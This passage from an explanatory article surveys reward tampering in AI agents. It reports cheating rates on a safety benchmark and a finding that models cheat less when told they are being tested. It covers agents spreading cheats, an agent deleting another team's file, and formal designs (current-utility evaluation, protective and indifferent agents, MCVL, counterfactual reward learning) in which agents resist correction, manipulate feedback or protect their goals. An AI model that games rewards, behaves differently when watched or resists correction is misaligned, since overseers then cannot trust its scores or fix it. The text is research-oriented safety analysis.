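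These records partly supply the natural evidence that Uuk and colleagues found missing, since nobody planted tampering in them. But the percentages are rough. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. The harmless twins were made to resemble tampering, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits, but it also misses a quarter of the real cases. It identified the right part of the harness for only 40% of the planted edits, so the third column is especially uncertain. Wang and colleagues also ignore intent and whether an edit raised the score, so some of the findings may be careless programming.

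The persistence of the edits is harder to dismiss. In HyperAgents and DGM, Luna traced findings from the first ten iterations to the final agents of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. This lasting effect distinguishes changing the scoring function from changing a stored reward. Both systems also use scores to choose which versions to keep, so an edit that inflates the score could make itself more likely to be kept.

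### Current cheating rates

The newest models from several developers cheat much less than their predecessors on the reward hacking benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the tracker, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates for more of the 20 models tested.

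| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

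The rate dropped within single companies. It fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. The four open-weight models range from 16.6% to 44.1%. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

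Only some of this cheating is reward tampering. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This was a serious failure, but the agent never touched a score. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how often each model tampered with a reward register or scoring program in these scenarios.

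A low rate may also partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, with tentative results, on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On the wider benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan puts both at 4.1%, so the choice of scenarios evidently matters a great deal.

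Agents may also cheat more when they see that a teammate has cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that an automated check had accepted. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record. Rates for agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to large groups, such as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages about deceiving a benchmark's scorer in July 2026.

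## Scoring the future with today's reward function

A penalty for tampering fails if the agent can replace the reward function before the penalty applies. Current-utility evaluation removes the agent's reason to replace the function. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan, scores it with its current reward function, and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It does not predict what number will later appear in its reward register.

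Over ten steps, the cleaning robot earned −45 if it picked up its ten pieces of dirt and 0 if it rewrote its program. A robot that uses current-utility evaluation uses today's program to score the camera images it expects to see. After a rewrite, those images would still show ten pieces of dirt at every step, so the total would be −100. Cleaning still earns −45, so it is now the better plan.

### One changed index

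Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They show that it differs from ordinary reward maximisation by a single index. Suppose an agent is choosing its action at time k, and the episode ends at time m. The two kinds of agent add up different quantities over the remaining steps, t = k + 1 to m:

standard reward maximiser: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-utility evaluation: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

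In the first sum, the program running at time t scores the state at time t. The agent's action can change that program, so the path Aₖ → Θₜ → Rₜ is open and tampering can increase the total. In the second sum, the program from time k scores every future state. Θₖ was already in place when the agent chose Aₖ, so there is no causal path from Aₖ to Θₖ. The total would be higher if Θₖ assigned higher rewards, but the agent can no longer change Θₖ.

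The register doesn't affect a future's total score, because the agent computes every score itself while planning. Two futures that differ only in whether someone has overwritten the stored number therefore get the same total.

The state Sₜ appears in both sums, as it should, because the agent does its task by changing it. But a real program works from readings of the state, so in practice the second sum is Σ R(Oₜ; Θₖ), where Oₜ is the observation. If the cleaning robot can put a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera in one step, today's program will detect no dirt in any later image, and the total is again 0. Current-utility evaluation therefore protects the reward signal and the reward function (links 1 and 2) but not the observation or the observation function (links 3 and 4).

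Everitt and colleagues say in their plain-language account that a current-utility agent also needs query access to the reward function, meaning that it can get the score of any state it imagines. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide this, because the usual agent receives rewards one at a time and never sees the program that computes them.

### Where the idea came from

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003, though later papers usually cite the 2007 version) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search for proofs. The same rule applies to its utility function, which it may replace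 only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

This protects the machine's goal, but the goal in Schmidhuber's main example is to collect as much reward as possible from external inputs. The rule doesn't stop the machine from interfering with whatever produces those inputs. One of his sample axioms assumes that only external inputs can change the bits that carry the reward. He also writes that in environments where the best strategy is to stimulate a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

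Requiring proof also means the machine has to pass up any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a difficulty with agents that approve changes to themselves by proof. If the designer gives such an agent too little power to reason about its successors, it can't approve obviously good changes, but too much power makes its logic inconsistent, and it may then approve obviously bad ones.

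Hibbard recounts that three papers at one conference in 2011 applied the mathematics of ideal rational agents to such questions. In one of them, Daniel Dewey proposed "observation-utility maximisers", agents that apply a utility function to their whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up reward inputs. He also allowed for an agent that is unsure which utility function is right. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent scores each possible future with the mix of utility functions it would believe in if that future came about, so it learns a reward function instead of scoring only with today's.

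Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's paper on self-modification defined agents that judge a possible future self by their present utility function. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also let the environment read and write the agent's program, so that an agent could in effect die. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) then proved that an agent will not modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when that strictly increases value as measured by its present utility function.

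### Protecting the function or ignoring the change

One causal path through the reward function remains, because the agent plans with Θₖ at time k but will plan with Θₖ₊₁ at the next step. If the two differ, the agent may undo its own work. For example, an agent whose program rewards rocks might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the user then corrects the program, the agent will push the rocks out to make room for diamonds. This conflict is called time-inconsistency. A standard reward maximiser doesn't have it, because a new program leaves its goal unchanged.

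Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to plan in this situation. The first takes the conflict into account. They call such an agent TI-considering, with TI short for time-inconsistency, and "protective" is a simpler name for it. A protective agent plans backwards. It works out what it would do at the last step under each reward function it might have by then, uses the answer to work out the step before, and continues back to the present. In doing so, it finds that a changed function would lead its later self to act against its present goal. In the diagram, the path is

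A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where Θ₁, today's function, computes R₃. The agent can't gain by making the future function more generous, but it can gain by keeping it the same. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals for this reason. The protective agent resists tampering by intruders and accidents, and it resists legitimate corrections just as much.

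The second kind of agent leaves the conflict out of its planning. Everitt and colleagues call it TI-ignoring, and "indifferent" is a simpler name. It chooses each action as if it would choose all later actions by today's function, although its later selves will use whatever function they have. In the diagram of this imagined future, Θ₂ has no path to any reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing the function or by preventing a change. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same method to design agents that don't resist interruption. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had earlier presented an "indifferent" agent for a related problem, in which an agent still learning its values has a reason to influence which values it ends up with.

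A designer might choose a protective agent if they are more worried about accidental changes to the reward function, or an indifferent agent if they are more worried that the user won't be able to change it. The indifferent agent is also simpler to program, because it doesn't have to predict future reward functions or how its later selves would respond to them.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, are naturally protective and that Q-learning may be naturally indifferent. SARSA updates its estimate of an action's value using the action it actually takes next, so interference with its later behaviour affects the estimates. Q-learning uses the best action it could have taken next, so later interference has less effect on what it learns.

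### Three agents in the rocks-and-diamonds grid

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld shows how much the choice matters. The grid has one diamond and two rocks, and its program starts with the two parameters swapped (−1 for diamonds, +1 for rocks) until a visit to the user's tile corrects them. Everitt and colleagues describe what an optimal agent of each kind does, which leads to these rewards per step once the agent has finished moving things:

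| Agent | Final diamond and rock parameters | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | +1, +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Protective | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Indifferent | +1, −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The protective agent uses today's faulty program to compare two futures. If it avoids the user, it will deliver two rocks and score 2 per step. If it meets the user, its later self will deliver the diamond, which today's program scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user and keeps its parameters. By the user's standards, it does worse than the agent that rewrites its own parameters, which delivers the diamond along with the rocks.

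The indifferent agent also plans at first to collect rocks. It assumes that it will keep collecting them whether or not it meets the user, so both futures score 2 and it has no reason to make a detour. Its direct route crosses the user's tile, where the program changes. From the next step on, it plans with the corrected program and goes for the diamond.

The good result in the last row depends partly on the layout. An indifferent agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would deliver the two rocks and end up with 2 and −2, like the protective agent. If a parameter tile lay on its direct route, the agent would step on it. Someone therefore has to make sure that the agent receives corrections and doesn't step on parameter tiles by accident.

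Everitt and colleagues also ran an experiment on a different version of the grid, where the program rewarded diamonds from the start and the agent could change the program by pushing a word in the written rules. The standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect the more numerous rocks. The current-utility agent left the word alone. It received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. Because the program was right to begin with, this experiment tests resistance to tampering but not openness to correction.

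### Proofs about self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines the same choices in a more general setting. At every step, the agent can replace its utility function or its whole policy with any other, just by deciding to. Everitt and colleagues give the agent this much power because if a design makes no harmful changes to itself even then, a weaker agent with the same design should also be safe.

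They compare three designs:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to modifying itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | The current one | Its current policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The current one | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

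The paper's example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its own utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at the time, so it submits the command. The first theorem shows that this is optimal for the agent, because every later step then gets the maximum score, whatever moves it makes on the board.

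A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it predicts that a later self with a constant utility function would have no reason to play well, and its present utility function gives lost games a low score. By the theorem for this agent, every policy it ever adopts will act optimally by its original utility function. If the agent adopted a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation, that policy would have a lower expected score than the old one, because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. An agent that was choosing optimally would therefore not have adopted it. Hibbard had shown that an optimal policy exists that doesn't modify itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random.

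"Realistic agent" is an older name for the protective agent. The ignorant agent is closely related to the indifferent one, and the theorem about it shows how indifference can be harmful. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy will stay in charge, so no change to itself affects the score, and it may change itself for the worse. A Mars rover of this kind that is about to hit a rock and wreck its computer would count the damage to the rock and the wheels but not the loss of its ability to drive.

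None of these results requires the designer to write a ban on self-modification into the utility function. The 2016 paper counts this as an advantage because some self-modifications are useful. For example, a program might rewrite itself to run faster while behaving in essentially the same way. A rule that permits such changes and forbids all others would be hard to write.

The realistic agent has three problems of its own, according to Everitt and colleagues. If its utility function is wrong, it resists correction. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learns, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. And if they built in random exploration, which usually slightly worsens its results in the short run, it has a reason to remove it. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. An agent that had to learn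 this from experience could make a disastrous change before it understood the consequences.

The theorem does not cover the agent's inputs. If the chess program could alter the board's software to report a win after every move, a realistic agent might do so, because its original utility function would score the false report as a real win.

### What has to be true of the reward function

The 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues depends on three assumptions about the reward function, each corresponding to an arrow missing from the diagram.

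The function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. No arrow then runs from Θₜ to a later state. The function is not private if others can read the program and respond to it. An agent negotiating with other software agents might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The change would be worth making even by the old function's standards, because the others would treat the agent better.

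The reward function is uninformative if it gives the agent no clues about how the world will develop. If the user's corrections reveal such clues, the function is informative, and a protective agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts. An indifferent agent that assumes its later selves won't look at future reward functions has no use for this information, so the reward function doesn't have to be uninformative for that agent.

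The function is state-based if its score for time t depends only on the state at time t and not on which reward function is running then. Suppose a designer tries to discourage tampering by adding a bonus of 1 for every step on which the original program is still installed. The bonus creates a new causal path from the agent's action, through the future program, to today's score. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, even an indifferent agent would now lose 1 per step if it met the user. It used to accept correction, but now it would avoid it by walking around the user, as the protective agent does.

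If all three assumptions hold, a protective agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning its reward function is to preserve it. If the function is private and state-based, an indifferent agent has no such goal. Everitt and colleagues expect the assumptions will often hold only partly, and recommend judging case by case how far they hold and what follows if they don't.

Helper agents create a problem that these assumptions don't cover. Suppose the indifferent agent in the grid could build a second robot, give it a copy of the faulty reward function, and send it to fetch rocks. Two robots deliver rocks faster than one, so building the helper scores well under today's function. The agent then meets the user, who corrects its program, but the helper still has the faulty reward function and keeps fetching rocks.

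The agent's indifference covers only its own reward function. The helper's function is part of the state of the world, like the rocks, and it affects how many rocks reach the goal area:

A₁ → helper's function → helper's actions → S₃ → R₃

An agent that would let the user change its program may still have reason, before the user corrects it, to keep the user away from a helper it has built. A protective agent has even more reason to build helpers, because a helper would keep pursuing the present goal even if the user corrected the agent. A designer could require every helper to accept corrections, but current-utility evaluation doesn't create that requirement.

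### Agents that don't imagine the future

All these results describe agents that predict future states and then score them. Many learning systems do neither. A model-free learner keeps an estimate of how much reward follows each action in each situation, and training moves the estimate towards the rewards the learner receives. If an action changes the reward program and higher rewards follow, the estimate for that action rises. The learner has no predicted state on which to run today's reward program, so there is no obvious place to make the change of index.

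In their plain-language account, Everitt and colleagues expect most model-based algorithms to convert to current-utility evaluation fairly easily and model-free ones to be harder. Their gridworld experiment shows one way to convert a model-free agent. They trained one estimate for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks, and the current program determined which estimate the agent maximised at each step. If the program changed, the agent switched to the other estimate, but the change did not raise either one. This worked because the designers knew in advance that every possible reward function depended on two things they could count. Nobody has a short list of such quantities for a task like writing useful software.

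*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tries a more general approach, MCVL. It adds a check to an ordinary learning algorithm that stores its experiences in memory and trains on them repeatedly. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward received and the situation that followed. MCVL treats each new experience as a possible modification of the agent and checks whether learning from it would produce an agent that is acceptable by the current agent's values.

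The agent first trains on a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for any action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward from a given point onwards. After that, the check works as follows:

1. If the reward in a new experience is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
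2. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the stored experiences alone, and the other trains for equally long with the new experience included.
3. The agent simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its present reward model and value function.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If it scores worse, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode.

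In the gridworlds, each copy trained for 5,000 updates, and the agent scored it on 20 simulated runs of 30 steps. The long training matters because a single update hardly changes what the agent does. When the researchers compared the agent before and after one update, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value function and reward model had already learned to rate the hack highly, so the agent was no longer judging the hack by its original values.

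Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee that assumes the agent's scores are always within some margin ε of a policy's true value, though nothing ensures that ε is small. Under this assumption, the check rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. In every task, they compared it with the unprotected algorithm and with an "oracle" trained on the true reward. They also tried a much simpler alternative, in which the agent keeps its first reward model forever and learns from that instead of the rewards it receives.

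| Task | How the agent can earn unintended reward | Does a frozen reward model alone match the oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing a cell that pays +5, which moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present to penalise it | No |
| Tomato Watering | Stepping into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flipping a switch that makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | Yes |
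| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in a small hidden region for 15 steps, which pays +50 | Yes |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Running so hard that a simulated sensor fault adds a bonus | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | Running with the front of the body close to the ground, which triggers another simulated fault | Yes |

The unprotected algorithms learned the hacks, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks. This is good evidence that current-utility evaluation can work in a learning agent that starts without a hand-written reward function.

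The last column makes the check look less essential. Freezing the reward model is the simplest form of current-utility evaluation, since the agent scores everything with the function it had at the start, including any mistakes in it. This was enough in five tasks, but in Absent Supervisor nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. Without the check, the agent learned to exploit errors in the frozen model. Similarly, in one Ant run the agent drove its predicted reward far above anything it could have earned while its real performance collapsed.

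Tomato Watering is the only task in which the hack changes what the agent sees, and MCVL avoided the hack only because the researchers gave the agent a simulator that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The two sensor faults are easier cases than their name suggests, because the researchers added the bonus directly to the reward. These results are consistent with the theory that the method protects the reward function and the reward signal but needs outside help when the inputs are false.

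In most of the tests, the simulated runs in step 3 used the real rules of the environment. Opryshko and colleagues replaced those rules with a learned world model only in Box Moving, where the method still worked. So MCVL adds current-utility evaluation to an algorithm that doesn't plan ahead, but the check still needs a way to predict what the agent would do and what would happen as a result.

The method also depends on clean starting data. Without initial training in Box Moving, it hacked as much as the unprotected algorithm, but 300 steps of initial training prevented hacking in all ten runs. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected the data in a version of the task with the hack removed. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the hack. Small differences between the starting data and the real task could weaken the check. In Absent Supervisor,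 raising the number of supervisors from one to ten made it less consistent, although the change was purely visual. On the robot tasks, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

MCVL is more like the protective agent than the indifferent one. It predicts how learning would change its later behaviour and blocks changes that score worse under its current values. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. Their version of Rocks and Diamonds doesn't test this, because the agent starts with the right rewards. If the agent had first learned that rocks were good, a user's correction would appear as an unexpected reward that pushed it towards diamonds. The check compares only scores, so it would probably discard the correction for the same reason it discards a hack.

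## Learned reward models and the feedback behind them

An agent that rejects corrections is especially troublesome when its reward function is supposed to improve with use. Designers can rarely write a program that scores good advice or readable code, so they train a reward model on people's judgements and often keep training it while the agent works. The reward then comes at the end of a longer chain:

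world → what the person sees → person → feedback data → reward model → reward

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot rates its work every evening from a photo of the living room, and these ratings train the robot's reward model. The robot can sweep the dirt under the rug, which changes what the owner sees. It can also wear the owner down until they give top marks, submit ratings itself, or edit the reward model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Only editing the weights changes the reward function in the way earlier sections covered. The others are feedback tampering, which works through the data or the people that train the model.

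Feedback can mislead the reward model even when every part of the chain works. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils. It asks its supervisor which to make, but phrases the question so that the supervisor will almost certainly answer "paperclips". The supervisor answers freely and the data record the answer correctly, but the reward model learns the wrong thing because it doesn't account for the supervisor giving the same answer whatever they wanted. A more intelligent model would have discounted the answer. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent able to improve itself would probably improve its own intelligence and not its reward model's, so the reward model could fall further behind.

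The longer chain also has the advantage that human feedback can correct the reward. If a robot holds a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, a fixed reward program will keep giving the maximum reward. A learned model may do so at first, but an owner who sees the real floor can give a low rating, and retraining then lowers the reward. The robot then has to start cleaning or find another way to get the reward. Everitt and Hutter consider this a substantial but imperfect defence against false inputs. It stops working if the robot also gains control of the feedback.

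### Today's model and tomorrow's data

Whether current-utility evaluation protects the feedback depends on whether the agent considers future feedback when it plans. In the paperclip example, suppose the robot can make ten paperclips or two pencils an hour. Each item is worth 1 if it is what the supervisor wants and 0 if it isn't. Under the current reward model, there is a 0.5 probability that the supervisor wants paperclips and a 0.5 probability that the supervisor wants pencils.

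Everitt and Hutter call a reward function stationary if it scores every plan using only the data already received. An hour of making paperclips then scores 5 and an hour of making pencils scores 1, whatever the supervisor might say later. The robot gains nothing by asking the supervisor a question, whether leading or honest, so it makes paperclips.

A dynamic reward function scores each plan with the model as it will be after training on the feedback that the plan produces. An honest question is equally likely to lead to ten paperclips or two pencils, so it is worth 6 an hour on average. A leading question guarantees the answer "paperclips" and is worth 10. The route to the extra reward runs through the feedback data D:

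A₁ → D₂ → reward model → R₃

The robot doesn't need to alter the model's current weights or training code. Current-utility evaluation can still protect both, because the agent can score its plans with the current training procedure. But that procedure takes future data as input, and the agent's plan determines those data.

Designers have reasons to want an agent that anticipates feedback. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing before its reward model has learned this. With a stationary function, it pursues a plan to steal until someone corrects it. With a dynamic function, it may never start, because it expects the correction. A stationary function also creates time-inconsistency, since each new batch of data changes the objective. A protective agent would therefore have reason to block new data, and Everitt and Hutter warn that it could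 do this by incapacitating the people who provide the data. They recommend stationary functions only for indifferent agents.

Even an indifferent agent can tamper with feedback by accident. If the data consist of a single reward number and the agent happens to do something that inflates it, the model learns to rate the action as good and rewards it again, and each repetition strengthens the error.

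*Stable Pointers to Value II* locates the hard problem of wireheading in this part of the chain. Demski also describes a problem with the labels. Suppose people label recordings to teach a model what counts as building a bridge. The hypothesis "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept. More counterexamples can't rule it out, since people would have to label those too. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify invented cases, including worlds in which nobody is there to label anything. People would then have to understand the concepts the system has learned, which is also difficult.

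### Learning about a fixed target

An agent can plan for feedback without being rewarded for distorting it if its objective treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this direct learning. The objective uses the intended parameters Θ∗, and the feedback serves only as evidence about them. The agent can't change Θ∗, just as a doctor can't change which disease a patient has by choosing a different test.

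The mathematical reason is a basic property of Bayesian learning, in which an agent updates its probabilities according to how likely each hypothesis made the evidence. Before it asks a question, the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards must average out to the ones it holds now:

Σ P(answer) × P(wants paperclips | answer) = P(wants paperclips)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5. An honest question moves the probability to 1 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. A leading question always gets the answer "paperclips", so the answer carries no information and leaves the probability at 0.5. The robot then makes paperclips and expects 5 an hour, while the honest question is still worth 6. The leading question is now the worse choice, although it was the better one for the agent with the dynamic reward function.

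Everitt and colleagues use the path rule to prove a more general result. They adapt the three assumptions behind current-utility evaluation, assuming that the feedback is private, that it is uninformative about how the world will develop, and that the reward doesn't depend on it directly. Every path from the feedback to a reward then passes through one of the agent's own actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

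In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible and then collects the right objects. The indifferent agent meets the user only because the user's tile lies on its route.

The theorem guarantees that the agent wants accurate feedback, but it does not limit how the agent gets it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. In the paperclip example, an honest answer is worth 6 − 5 = 1 an hour to the robot. If none of the reward functions it considers possible penalizes frightening the supervisor, the robot has a reason to obtain the answer by force.

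The result also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended reward function. To interpret feedback, the agent needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each possible intended reward function. The designer has to supply this likelihood function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience which feedback goes with which reward. One common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption fits a user pursuing their own goals but not feedback that the agent has tampered with.

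If the designer's likelihood function treats every answer as sincere, the robot expects both questions to be equally informative and has no reason to prefer the leading one. But if it happens to ask the leading question, it becomes certain that the supervisor wants paperclips. An agent can also make the opposite error and ignore a correction because it wrongly considers it uninformative.

The guarantee also requires the agent's predictions and its reward learning to use the same beliefs. If the agent knows that the supervisor will answer "paperclips" but a separate, naive reward model treats the answer as real evidence, the leading question yields 10 again. Everitt and Hutter propose a test for such systems. Before acting, the agent compares the reward model's current probabilities with those it expects the model to have after the plan, and rejects the plan if they differ. An honest question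 passes because the expected probability stays at 0.5, while a leading question fails because it moves the probability to 1. However, an agent that can predict perfectly what the model will learn may reject every plan, including harmless ones.

### The reward function that would have resulted

A second design lets the agent keep an ordinary reward model but fixes the circumstances in which people train it. The designer specifies a safe policy, a simple way of behaving that puts little pressure on the user. The agent estimates what reward function the user would have produced if it had followed that policy from the start, and it uses this counterfactual reward function to score what actually happens. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with three instructions that refer to an envelope:

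- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect this.
- Maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time. The agent can write its own reward function and put it in.
- Maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but the message gives it no information about what someone else would have written.

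Everitt and colleagues model this with two copies of most nodes in the diagram, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The actual states and the counterfactual reward function both have arrows to the reward, but no path leads from the agent's actual actions to the counterfactual reward function. Under the three assumptions they used for current-utility evaluation, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

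In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the program can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it can collect diamonds without visiting the user.

With this design, no one has to specify a likelihood, but the agent has to predict how the user would have responded under the safe policy. It can learn to do this from experience if the user responds to events in a stable way. However, the agent may disregard real corrections, because a user's objection to something that would never have happened under the safe policy isn't part of the counterfactual feedback. Everitt and Hutter also point out that the agent can't ask for the information it needs, and gets it only if the safe policy would have come across it. They suggest a policy that explores at random or seeks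 knowledge, but such a policy may put more pressure on the user than one that does very little.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either form of learning with making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can then replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

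### Unbiased learning that an agent can still manipulate

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two conditions on a learning process. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine which reward function is right, so that the agent can only discover those facts. It is unriggable if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to influence an unriggable one.

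In one example, a child decides which career to pursue by asking one parent and accepting the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor's gives 1.

If the parents are certain to agree on a career but the child doesn't know which one, asking either parent reveals an existing fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the result still depends on the child's choice, and no fact about the world settles which career is right.

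A chess example shows how much harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the probability that a white victory is the rewarded outcome is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged but pairs each reward function with the opposite side.

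Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a four-by-three gridworld. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions. The researchers compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one whose safe policy was to go to the mother, and counted her answer as correct.

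| What the parents would say | Type of process | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
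| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the mother's answer is already certain, but the agent has to hear it before the banker's reward function applies. The agent wastes four steps, which leaves it worse off under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of the reward functions. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer would lead to less reward.

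They also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The chess process has such a counterpart, and an agent that behaves optimally under it still tries to lose. So an uninfluenceable process stops the agent from manipulating its target, but the designer may still have chosen a bad target.

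The requirement is also hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle much more in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Why feedback should come from elsewhere

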